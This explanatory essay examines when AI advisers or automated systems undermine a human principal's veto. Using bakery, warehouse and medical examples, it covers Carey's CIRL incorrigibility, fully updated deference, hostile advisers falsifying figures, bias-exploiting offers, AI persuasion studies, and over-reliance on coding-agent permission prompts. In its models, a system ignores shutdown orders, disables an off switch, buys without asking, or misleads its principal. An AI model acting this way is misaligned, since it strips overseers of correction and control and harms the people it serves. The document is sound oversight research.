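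An assistant can also learn the wrong lesson from a refusal. Suppose the owner cares mostly about price but will never leave her present mill because the miller is her brother, which the assistant doesn't know. In the assistant's model, an owner who cares mostly about consistency refuses a cheap mill with variable flour nine times in ten, and one who cares mostly about price refuses it once in ten. The assistant proposes three such mills, and she refuses them all. The probability it assigns to her caring mostly about consistency rises from 50% to 90% after the first refusal, 98.8% after the second, and 99.86% after the third.

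The assistant now has to buy butter. Buying from an expensive dairy with very even quality would be worth +4 to a consistency-minded owner and −6 to a price-minded one. The assistant calculates that the owner's veto on this purchase is worth only 0.008, so if asking takes any noticeable effort, it will buy without asking and the owner will lose 6. Her refusals protected her from three unwanted flour contracts, but they also made the assistant confident in the wrong reward. More refusals like these would make it even more confident, because Bayes' rule can only move probability among the rewards in the model.

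De Peuter and Kaski cite work by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which found that a wrong model of people's biases can lead to poor estimates of what they want. It also found that biases can make behaviour more informative when the model describes them correctly. The remedy is therefore to include people's biases in the model, which requires someone to think of them first.

The assistant could look for signs that its model is missing something. One such sign is that the owner would also refuse the steady mill, which either kind of owner in the model should accept. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) discusses a check of this sort that Milli and colleagues proposed. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) For a fixed number of steps, the system does whatever the person tells it. Afterwards, it acts on its own estimate of what she wants if its model predicted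 her orders accurately, and otherwise it keeps obeying her.

Carey shows how a system could pass this check and still be dangerous. Suppose it treats a good action and a bad one as the same. In the bakery, the assistant's records might have a single entry for butter, salted or unsalted. The owner orders unsalted butter every day, and the assistant correctly predicts "butter" each time. When it takes over the ordering, it orders salted butter every day. If it confused shutting down with another action, it could ignore every instruction to shut down and still detect no error in its model.

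*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a similar risk in systems that modify themselves. A system might drop a concept such as consent because it seems unnecessary for earning reward, and would then treat people's corrections about consent as noise. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

In Carey's main example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a bold one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The bold action is worth either 2 or −50. The human recommends an action, and the system decides what to do. In 10% of cases, the system's programmers made a sign error in the reward, so the system believes that the bold action is worth 2 + 52θ.

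The faulty system has the right probabilities for θ, so it is as unsure about θ as the working one. But it assigns the bold action a value of 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action every time, whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases the human loses 50 as a result, which lowers her average by 2.5. Even if she always gives the best advice, her average reward is about −1.05, and she would do better not to use the system.

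Carey then adds a chance to shut the system down partway through the bold action, for a reward of 0. This makes no difference, because the faulty system values carrying on at 2 or more and ignores the order. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes the system's beliefs about the reward are correct. Building the system to obey every shutdown order, whatever its beliefs, does help. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system takes the bold one anyway. The reward is 1 with a working system and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

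Even this protection fails if the system can take the bold action without passing the point where the human can stop it. Carey considers rewarding the system for accepting shutdown, but if the reward is large enough, a working system shuts itself down too. A reward exactly equal to what the system expects to lose works only if avoiding the switch leaves it worse off. If it gains even slightly by avoiding the switch, for example by reusing the switch's parts, it will do so. Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small shutdown module that they can verify separately, and for a system that has no incentive to remove the module even when the rest of its code is wrong. The paper leaves open how to build such a system.

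The argument applies to any mistake that leaves the system sure an action is good, because that certainty removes its reason to listen. The bakery assistant's mistake about the brother is one example. The sign error is a deliberately simple case, and testing might catch an error this crude.

### When the system has nothing left to learn

Some critics doubt that uncertainty can make a system defer for long, even if its programmers made no mistakes. A system that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns, and it may eventually learn everything the principal's behaviour can teach it. AI safety researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the extreme case for the off-switch game. If the system is certain of the reward, proposing an action for the human to approve is optimal only if she never errs, because the system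 expects that overruling it can only lower the reward.

An assistant can have no reason to consult its owner even when it is uncertain what she wants. Suppose it still gives a 10% chance to her being price-minded, but has learned that she would answer its question the same way whether or not she is. Asking her would not reduce its uncertainty.

The assistant may also find other ways to learn about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the only source of this information. If there were others, a robot might disable its off switch, learn about the reward from them and then decide for itself. An assistant that can read the owner's accounts and emails might stop asking her long before it is certain what she wants.

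*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) similarly argues that a capable system has a reason to weaken human oversight, even if its goal is benign, when it treats that goal as settled and expects no useful correction from people. To such a system, oversight is only a risk of interruption. Clark accepts that the argument doesn't cover systems that are genuinely uncertain about their goals, and that people dispute how many systems treat their goals as settled.

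One reply is that a system that has learned the true reward doesn't need correcting. If the assistant really knows what the owner wants, she loses nothing when it stops asking, except her say in the decision, if she values having one. This is reasonable, but the assistant can't tell from its own confidence whether it has learned the true reward or a mistaken one. In the butter example, it was 99.86% sure and wrong. The owner most needs a veto when the assistant is sure of the wrong reward, but the assistant is then no longer uncertain enough to give her one.

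Another reply is that learning never finishes, because people change and new decisions raise new questions. An assistant that knows everything about the owner's preferences for flour may still know nothing about which oven she would want. A well-designed system therefore keeps asking for longer. But this helps only if its model allows for the change. An assistant that assumes *w* is fixed for life will treat a real change in her preferences as noise.

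Designers could instead make the system permanently less certain than its evidence warrants, but the off-switch experiments showed that this makes it less useful. Carey adds that the system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, including mistakes the designers haven't thought of, and that no computer can reason over every possible world and reward.

The most convincing reply is to stop relying on the system's uncertainty to protect the veto. Carey's shutdown module does this by obeying the human whatever the rest of the system believes. An adviser that cannot sign contracts does it more simply, because nothing is bought until the owner orders it, however sure the adviser is that she wants the expensive butter. A hybrid lacks this protection when it decides for itself whether to ask, because the mistake that leads it to choose the wrong dairy also leads it to conclude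 that asking is unnecessary. Its designers can restore the protection by fixing in advance which decisions always go to the owner.

Even then, she can correct the adviser only through the offers it shows her. An adviser that is sure she cares about consistency will stop showing her cheap dairies, and she can't use a veto to ask for an offer she has never seen.

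## Can advice mislead a principal who keeps the final say?

A veto protects the principal only if she can tell bad proposals from good ones, and much of what she knows about a proposal may come from the adviser. An adviser can therefore mislead her while she still makes the final decision, even when the two want exactly the same thing.

### A warning that sounds like a routine question

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at full speed. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound or about to give way. The operator can't read the sensors, but only she knows how much each outcome would matter to her.

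| Result | Reward | Chance if the shelf is sound | Chance if it is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |
| Item drops | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 15% | 0% |
| Faster pick | +500 | 80% | 0% |

On average, the retrieval is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is broken. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance the shelf is broken, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let the robot go ahead.

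The robot can start at once or ask the operator first, at a cost of 100. If she treats the question as routine, she still puts the chance of a broken shelf at 30% and says yes, so asking wastes 100 and changes nothing. A robot that can predict her answer won't ask, and if the shelf is broken, the robot will probably topple the stack. Neither of them wants this accident, and the operator would stop the retrieval if she knew what the robot knows about the bracket.

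The question helps if she reads it as a warning. Suppose they have agreed that the robot asks only when the shelf is broken. When the robot asks, she knows the retrieval is worth −840 and refuses. She gains 430 if the shelf is sound, and if it is broken, her only loss is from being asked. Her average gain is 271 instead of 49.

The robot can't be sure that she would refuse, because it doesn't know her rewards. In the example, it thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the kind of operator who would lose nothing from the retrieval even with a broken shelf. Averaged over both kinds of operator, the agreement still adds 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per retrieval. Asking is worthwhile if the robot thinks the chance that she would refuse is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on how often shelves break, because the robot asks only when one has.

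An adviser that needs approval for everything can't warn her just by asking, because it asks before safe retrievals too. She would approve every request and lose 51 on average, including the loss from asking. She would refuse a routine request only if she thought the chance of a broken shelf was above 34%, so she is most likely to approve dangerous proposals from a robot with a good record. To warn her, a robot that can only advise has to tell her about the bracket.

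If the robot keeps proposing the same retrieval, she can also learn from the results. In this warehouse, one retrieval from a broken shelf is enough to make her start refusing. Stacks topple and items drop only when the shelf is broken. Even a normal pick is twice as likely with a broken shelf as with a sound one, so seeing one raises her estimate that the shelf is broken from 30% to about 46%, which is above her threshold for refusing.

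The robot can speed up her learning by asking whenever the shelf is broken. In this version of the game, she understands what a question means only after she has answered it, so she says yes the first time and refuses from the second question on. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before, asking is better than never asking when the robot puts the chance that she would refuse above about 13%. But whether she learns from results or from questions, the first dangerous retrieval goes ahead. If one accident could do permanent harm, she and the robot need to agree on what a question means before they start.

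### Knowing more and deciding less

In the file-deletion game that Garber and colleagues analysed, the assistant asked only about the new code, so the user also learned something from being asked.

It might seem that a better-informed user should get more of a say. Garber and colleagues found a variant of the game in which she gets less. Her computer now runs one of three versions, the assistant has code of type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely. These are the rewards for running the code:

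| Her computer | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the principal can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask before running code, which is worth 1 on average. If she can see the whole number, it should run code A without asking and ask only about code B, which is worth about 1.33. She then knows that any question is about code B, and she can refuse exactly when it would crash her computer. But if she has version 1.1 and the assistant has code A, the code runs without her being asked, at a loss of 2. Seeing the whole number makes her better off on average but leaves her in control of fewer decisions.

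Better communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues proved that in some games, letting the assistant send one more kind of message turns an assistant that always asks into one that hardly ever asks. This doesn't happen if the assistant can tell the principal everything it has observed.

These results assume that the principal understands the assistant's policy and draws the right conclusion from the fact that it asked her. Garber and colleagues also studied a person who ignores what the question implies, a case they consider more realistic. Giving such a person more information can lower the reward, so a helpful assistant may have a reason to withhold it.

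Suppose the bakery's adviser can test a cheap batch of flour and proposes it to the owner only if it is dry. Dry flour gains her 4 whatever she bakes, while damp flour loses her 6 in a week of bread orders and nothing in a week of biscuit orders. Dry and damp are equally likely, and so are bread and biscuits. The owner judges each proposal as though the adviser had not tested the flour. If she doesn't know the week's orders, she expects the flour to be worth +0.5 and buys it, which gains her 2 on average over all weeks, including those with no proposal. If she knows the orders, she still buys in biscuit weeks, but in bread weeks she expects −1 and turns down dry flour that would have gained her 4, so her average falls to 1.

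The adviser could therefore double its value to her by hiding the order book. Telling her that the flour is dry would be better, but that works only if she listens, and the person in Garber and colleagues' model ignores everything the assistant communicates.

### When the adviser may be working against her

So far the adviser has wanted what the principal wants. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study an adviser that may want the opposite. In one example, a treatment works for 40% of patients and fails for the other 60%. Treating a patient is worth +1 if the treatment works and −1 if it fails, and not treating is worth 0. A doctor who knows nothing else treats nobody and gets 0.

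The doctor then gives an AI adviser one more fact about each patient, which splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The adviser reports what share of each group needs the treatment. The doctor can't check those shares, but she can check that together they imply that 40% of all patients need it. She treats a group if the adviser reports that at least half of it needs the treatment. Suppose that everyone in the smaller group actually needs the treatment and nobody in the larger group does.

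| What the adviser reports | Need in the smaller group | Need in the larger group | Whom the doctor treats | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 100% | 0% | The smaller group | +0.4 |
| A lie | 0% | 67% | The larger group | −0.6 |

Her check doesn't catch the lie because two thirds of 60% is 40%. She decides about every patient and reasons correctly from the figures she has, yet she treats exactly the patients who don't need treatment. Her veto has no value here because the only evidence she could use to refuse comes from the adviser.

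Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit what the adviser can see. Suppose the doctor gives it only a fact that singles out slightly less than 20% of patients. To get the rest treated, the adviser would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. That would be more than 40% of all patients, which contradicts the doctor's data. The adviser can therefore influence only the small group's treatment, and the doctor's reward lies between about −0.2 and +0.2.

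The size of the group matters a lot. If the fact singled out 25% of patients, the adviser could claim that 53% of the others needed treatment. In the worst case, the principal would treat all of the others, and the treatment would help 15 of every 100 patients and fail 60, for a reward of −0.45. In the best case, she would gain only 0.25.

How much she should reveal depends on how much she trusts the adviser. If she considers only the best and worst cases, her choice depends on the chance she gives the worst case. If that chance is below one third, she should reveal the fact that splits patients 40 to 60. If it is between one third and one half, she should reveal the fact that singles out just under 20% of patients. If it is above one half, she should tell the adviser nothing and treat nobody.

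In a version dated June 2026, *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) has the AI choose the patients itself instead of advising the doctor, and the system's designer fixes in advance what share of each group it will treat. The paper shows that the designer does at least as well this way as with the earlier kind of adviser. For any set of patients that an adviser's figures would lead the doctor to treat, the designer could set a quota of the same size, and the quota stops a hostile system from inflating the number. In the 40% example, a quota of 40% leaves the best case at +0.4 and improves the worst from −0.6 to −0.4.

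The improvement comes from the quota, and a doctor who takes advice can set one too, so this result does not by itself favour automation. If she treats only the 40% of patients whom the adviser ranks highest, her loss from a hostile adviser is again at most 0.4.

A quota alone doesn't improve the trade-off, because it reduces the possible gain and the possible loss by the same amount. Limiting the AI's information as well can improve it. In the new version's main example, the treatment works for 4/9 of patients, and an AI with unrestricted information and a quota of 4/9 produces a reward between −4/9 and +4/9. The designer could instead set the quota at 1/6 and supply only information that never lets the AI single out patients with less than a 1/3 chance of benefiting. In the best case, everyone the AI treats benefits, and the reward is +1/6. In the worst case, a third of them do, and the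 reward is −1/18, so the possible gain is three times the possible loss.

When a treatment usually fails, the AI can be allowed to learn which patients would clearly benefit but not which would clearly suffer, because a hostile system would use the knowledge of who would suffer to choose whom to harm. When a treatment usually works, the rule is reversed. Fudenberg and Liang also find that a cautious designer should stop using the AI first for groups where the right decision is already fairly clear. In their example, the treatment works for 10% of patients over 75, 70% of those aged 40 to 75, and about 44% of younger adults. As the designer grows more cautious, she stops using the AI for the oldest group first and the youngest last.

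Few systems would be as hostile as the one in this model. Fudenberg and Liang note that a system's goal can also differ from its designer's because developers trained it on a measurable proxy, but they leave partial disagreement to later work. They also assume the designer can choose the limits on information. With real medical records, it would be hard to know how much the remaining facts reveal, and a capable AI might infer a hidden fact from the ones it can see. The model also covers only a single decision, so the doctor cannot notice over time that her patients aren't recovering.

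### When the adviser knows her biases

An adviser with no hostile aim can also mislead a principal if it predicts her choices well but is wrong about what she wants. De Peuter and Kaski's adviser, for example, scores a suggestion by how likely she is to accept it and by its estimated value to her. If a bias makes her more likely to accept a suggestion the adviser rates highly, the adviser's search will tend to use that bias, even though nobody programmed it to manipulate her.

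Take the bakery's assistant that was wrongly 99.86% sure of a consistency-minded owner, who would gain 4 from the expensive dairy. The real owner is price-minded and would lose 6. Suppose this assistant can't buy anything itself, so it needs her agreement. It also knows that people find an expensive offer more attractive when they see it beside an even more expensive one. Its model of how owners respond is accurate:

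| How the assistant presents the dairy | Chance that a consistency-minded owner accepts | Chance that a price-minded owner accepts |
|---|---|---|
| On its own, with the price first | 90% | 10% |
| Beside a far more expensive dairy | 95% | 70% |

The assistant estimates that the plain offer is worth about 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and the comparison about 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, so it shows her the comparison for an expected gain of 0.2. She then loses 4.2 on average, seven times the 0.6 she would have lost with the plain offer.

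An assistant that knew nothing about this bias would have no reason to prefer the comparison. One that knew about the bias but was unsure of her reward would avoid the comparison. If the two kinds of owner are equally likely, the plain offer is worth 1.5 and the comparison −0.2, because the comparison weakens the refusals that protect an owner who cares about price. The assistant should use the comparison only when it is more than about 95% sure that she cares about consistency. So the accurate model of her does harm when the assistant is also wrongly confident about her reward.

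The comparison also makes the assistant's mistake harder to notice. An owner who cares about price refuses the plain offer nine times in ten but the comparison only three times in ten, so the assistant is less likely to get a refusal, which would be evidence that it is wrong about her.

In this example, even an assistant that was right about the owner would gain little from using the bias, because an owner who values consistency usually accepts the plain offer anyway. In general, a principal who judges fairly well has little to gain from an adviser that works around her judgement, and she can lose a lot if the adviser is wrong.

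The adviser needs a model of the principal's biases to interpret her answers, so removing them from the model isn't a good solution. Designers could let it use the model to interpret answers but not to choose how to present an offer, for example by having every offer appear in the same format. The adviser would still choose which offers to show and in what order. To stop it from adding the far more expensive dairy just for contrast, designers could score each offer by how much the adviser expects it to benefit her if she buys it, ignoring its effect on her other choices.

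### How well AI systems persuade

An adviser that talks to its principal can try to persuade the principal as well as arrange offers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that tried to win them over, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The researchers compared their shifts in opinion with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

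| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

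The fourth experiment measured an action, how much of a £1 bonus people chose to give to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

A principal with an adviser is in a somewhat different position from the participants, who were talking to strangers about public policy. The bakery owner would be deciding about her own business, which she knows well. Knowledge seems to help a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade. An ordinary adviser has no such instruction, but one that scores its suggestions partly by how likely the principal is to accept them has a similar incentive.

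Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. This is less reassuring about decisions than about opinions. If the adviser talks the owner into a year's contract, she may have changed her mind by the summer, but the contract will still have months to run.

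Persuasion can also let an adviser influence decisions outside its assigned task. A system that can only order flour can do no more harm than bad flour orders can. But a system that advises the owner on flour could also talk her into borrowing money for a bigger oven, because it works through her authority, which covers the whole business. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with the wrong goals could use persuasion on the people who audit them.

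### Does having to persuade make an adviser explain itself?

One argument for advice is that an adviser has to give reasons. If it needs the owner's signature on a contract, it has to tell her why she should sign, whereas an automating system can sign without explaining anything. She can check the adviser's reasons, and they leave a record that someone else can examine later.

The argument works well when the principal can easily check the adviser's reasons. If the warehouse robot tells the operator that a bracket is about to give way, she can send someone to look at it. The argument works less well for the doctor, who could only check whether the adviser's figures added up.

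The persuasion experiments also suggest that an adviser under pressure to persuade may do best by giving a great many reasons. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People barely noticed falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

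These are correlations, so they don't prove that more claims cause more persuasion. The conversations were also single encounters with a median length of 14 minutes, whereas an owner who works with the same adviser for a year can see which of its claims about flour turn out to be true. Still, the results are evidence against relying on the listener to keep a persuasive adviser honest. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the system.

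One of their experiments suggests a change designers could make. They slowed the AI to a human pace, about 92 seconds per message, and cut its messages from 294 words to about 55, roughly the length of the debaters'. Its claims fell to about 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Such limits would give the owner fewer claims to check and more time to check them. But the slowed AI was as persuasive as those debaters, so an adviser with the wrong goal could still talk her into a bad contract.

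## How reliably do people refuse bad advice?

A principal with a veto can still accept bad proposals, which researchers call *over-reliance*, or refuse good ones, which they call *under-reliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that how often she agrees with the system measures neither, because she may have reached the same answer without its help.

### One accuracy figure, two kinds of error

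In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to each decide whether the asking prices in 16 adverts were reasonable or too high. An AI system gave its verdict on every advert, and the researchers picked the adverts so that it was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical details, with a written explanation for each.

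| | Overall verdict only | All verdicts, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Good advice refused | 32.2% | 22.6% |
| Bad advice accepted | 56.2% | 64.6% |

People who saw the fuller display accepted more of the system's advice, both good and bad. This improved accuracy by five percentage points because three quarters of the system's verdicts were right. If only three in ten had been right, and the rates at which people accepted good and bad advice had not changed, the fuller display would have lowered accuracy from 51% to 48%.

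The rise in accepted bad advice is less certain than the gain in accuracy. The study tested four versions of the display, and the differences between them in how often people refused bad advice could have been due to chance. Mishra and colleagues also compared everyone who saw the separate verdicts with everyone who didn't. Those who saw them refused bad advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for those who didn't, a difference less easily explained by chance (p = 0.04).

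Error rates like these would change what an adviser should propose, because they are all above about 19%, the limit beyond which acting on the safe option A is better than proposing the risky option B. With the car buyers' error rates for the simpler display, proposing B is worth about 0.19 and proposing A about 0.68, so the adviser should propose A. Proposing the long shot with mean −1 and standard deviation 2 would lose the principal about 0.52 each time with the simpler display and about 0.60 with the fuller one, even though the fuller display made people more accurate about cars. These figures assume that people err equally often whether the stakes are high or low.

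### When the person already has the right answer

Someone who accepts bad advice may have given up a correct view, or may have already made the same mistake on her own. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases, using ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People who started with the right answer kept it 80% of the time when the AI contradicted them, while those who started with the wrong answer switched only 34% of the time when the AI was right.

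People who had already formed a view were therefore more stubborn than gullible. But the AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, and people initially disagreed with it in only 13%. In the other 10%, they had made the same mistake as the AI and saw no reason to refuse its advice. Assuming nobody changed an answer that the AI agreed with, people refused about 45% of the bad advice overall, and about four fifths of the bad advice they accepted matched a mistake they had already made. That refusal rate is close to the 44% among the car buyers who saw only the overall verdict.

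Berger and colleagues suggest asking the person and the AI separately, and bringing in a second person if they disagree. In their data, this method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than giving people the AI's advice. Here too there was a trade-off, because when the AI was wrong, the new method was right 11.9 points less often. It also needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A second person could help a bakery owner judge whether flour is damp, but couldn't settle a disagreement about what she wants.

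A second AI system is a poor substitute if it makes the same mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of AI systems, and wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. When two systems gave the same wrong answer, the figure rose above 10%. The car buyers were also more likely to accept the overall verdict when they were shown that the photo verdict and the technical verdict matched, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the adverts so that matching verdicts were no more reliable than conflicting ones. Showing them a conflict did not change their decisions.

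Expertise makes people somewhat better at refusing bad advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the members of the public 75.5% of the time. People who saw no suggestion were wrong less often on the same questions, so the advice caused some of these errors.

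These results fit an older pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were mostly in tasks that involved making decisions. This comparison doesn't give the two error rates, and the AI systems in it are now old. According to a summary by the business school MIT Sloan, combinations are most likely to succeed where people working alone outperform the AI, which is encouraging for advice about a person's own goals.

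### Goals that only the person knows

In all the tasks above, the researchers knew the correct answer. In the bakery example, only the owner knows which flour suits her, and the question is whether she would refuse flour that doesn't. Few experiments have measured this. Peng and colleagues came close when they counted how many choices matched their users' preferences, but didn't measure how often people turned down an unsuitable proposal.

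Other studies look at people who have relevant information that an algorithm lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites Balakrishnan and colleagues' finding that people rely too much on an algorithm when their own knowledge is more valuable, and too little when that knowledge is less valuable. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which people followed AI advice even when the advice contradicted clear evidence and hurt them or others.

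The owner probably knows what she wants better than the car buyers knew what a car was worth. Berger and colleagues found that people usually keep a correct answer, which suggests that she would keep a firm preference. But a proposal is often bad because of consequences she has to foresee. She may know that she hates uneven loaves but not that this flour will produce them, which puts her in much the same position as someone judging a used car.

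### Why people follow

One reason people accept bad advice is lack of time. *Discretion in the Loop* cites a study by Snyder and colleagues, which found that people rely on an algorithm more when they have to decide quickly. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when they were rushed or when little was at stake.

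Another reason is that the earlier advice was good. One of the 12 said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Reading less closely can be a sensible use of time. Suppose one proposal in 50 is bad, and accepting a bad one loses the owner 6. Reading carefully enough to catch every bad proposal would save her only 0.12 per proposal on average, which may be less than her time is worth. If the adviser improves until one proposal in 500 is bad, the saving drops to 0.012. As an adviser gets better, its principal has less reason to read closely, so she is less likely to catch the bad proposals that remain.

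People may also not notice that they have stopped checking properly. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes code on its own. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a fault that passed them. Participants readily spotted the faults that made the checks fail. They often missed the faults that passed while feeling very confident, in some cases because they had run only general checks that could not have revealed the fault. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) similarly found that people who read the log of steps taken by an agent that operates a computer missed small errors with large effects.

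People may also follow advice because they want to avoid blame. If a doctor skips a test that software recommended and misses a disease, she may have to explain why she rejected the recommendation.

### When no recommendation is better

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, put this blame into a model. A person chooses between a safe option and a risky one. Choosing the safe option when the risky one would have turned out well loses c₁, and choosing the risky one when it turns out badly loses c₂. If she cares only about these losses, she takes the risk when she puts the chance of a bad outcome at or below

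c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

Now suppose that a mistake costs her an extra Δ if she made it against the system's recommendation. When the system recommends the risky option, her limit rises to

(c₁ + Δ) / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ),

and when it recommends the safe option, her limit falls to

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

The extra loss could come from an audit or an angry employer. It could also be her own regret, if she measures her losses against the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess call such preferences *recommendation-dependent*.

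Suppose the bakery's owner employs a manager to buy flour. Refusing good flour loses the bakery 4 and buying bad flour loses it 6, so the manager should buy if the chance of bad flour is at most 40%. If she would suffer an extra 5 in blame for refusing good flour that the assistant had recommended, she buys whenever the chance is at most 60%. At 55% she still buys, even though she has the authority to refuse and correctly judges that the flour is probably bad. Buying then loses the bakery 3.3 on average, while refusing would lose it 1.8.

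Advice can be worse than no advice when people are penalized more for mistakes they make against it. Suppose good and bad flour are equally likely and any mistake loses the bakery 1 unit. The manager's own test of a sample is right 80% of the time, and the assistant's recommendation is right 60% of the time, independently of her test. With no assistant, she follows her test and is wrong 20% of the time. When her test and the assistant disagree, there is about a 73% chance that her test is right, so she should still follow it. But if a mistake against the assistant's advice carries an extra penalty of 2 units for her, she will overrule it only when she is more than 75% sure. Because 73% falls short of that, she always follows the assistant and is wrong 40% of the time.

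McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings, every rule for giving recommendations does worse than giving none. Without the extra loss, this can't happen if the person interprets the recommendations correctly, because she can disregard information that doesn't help her. They suggest that the system should say "don't know" when it is unsure, which leaves the person free to use her own information and tells her that the case is close.

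The same model gives another reason why an adviser can be bolder than a system that acts. In one example, the person and the system each see a number drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The risky option turns out badly if the numbers add up to 1 or more, and a bad outcome loses four times as much as a missed opportunity. A system that acts alone should take the risk only if its number is at most 0.2. Without any blame, an adviser should recommend the risk if its number is at most 0.5, because the person will combine the recommendation with her own number. The adviser should recommend risks less often if the person is reluctant to overrule a recommendation to take one, and more often if she is reluctant to overrule a cautious recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess prove these last two results under some technical conditions and for small amounts of blame.

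Two experiments support giving advice selectively. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people predicted risks with an algorithm's help. Those who received its advice only at selected times predicted more accurately than those who always received it, and responded more to the advice they got. People who always saw the advice began to imitate the algorithm's past predictions in their own first guesses. If that happened to the bakery owner, she would gradually lose the independent view that makes her veto useful.

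*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports the other experiment, in which people made 25 imaginary hiring decisions with different recommendation systems. The most successful system was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were unsure. People using it did better than people without help and better than the best algorithm alone. Both experiments support selective advice, but they don't show that blame is the reason it works, because neither tested the effect of blame.

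### Approving what a coding agent does

People who use coding agents make many approval decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, and that 62% of users had at some point turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

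An approval rate of 97% doesn't show whether users caught the bad commands. Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, 10 of which are dangerous. A user who refuses all 10 dangerous commands and 20 harmless ones has an approval rate of 97%, but so does a user who refuses 30 harmless commands and approves all the dangerous ones.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse bad requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

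The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve too readily. Still, the true refusal rate would have to be several times higher than the measured one for permission requests to offer much protection.

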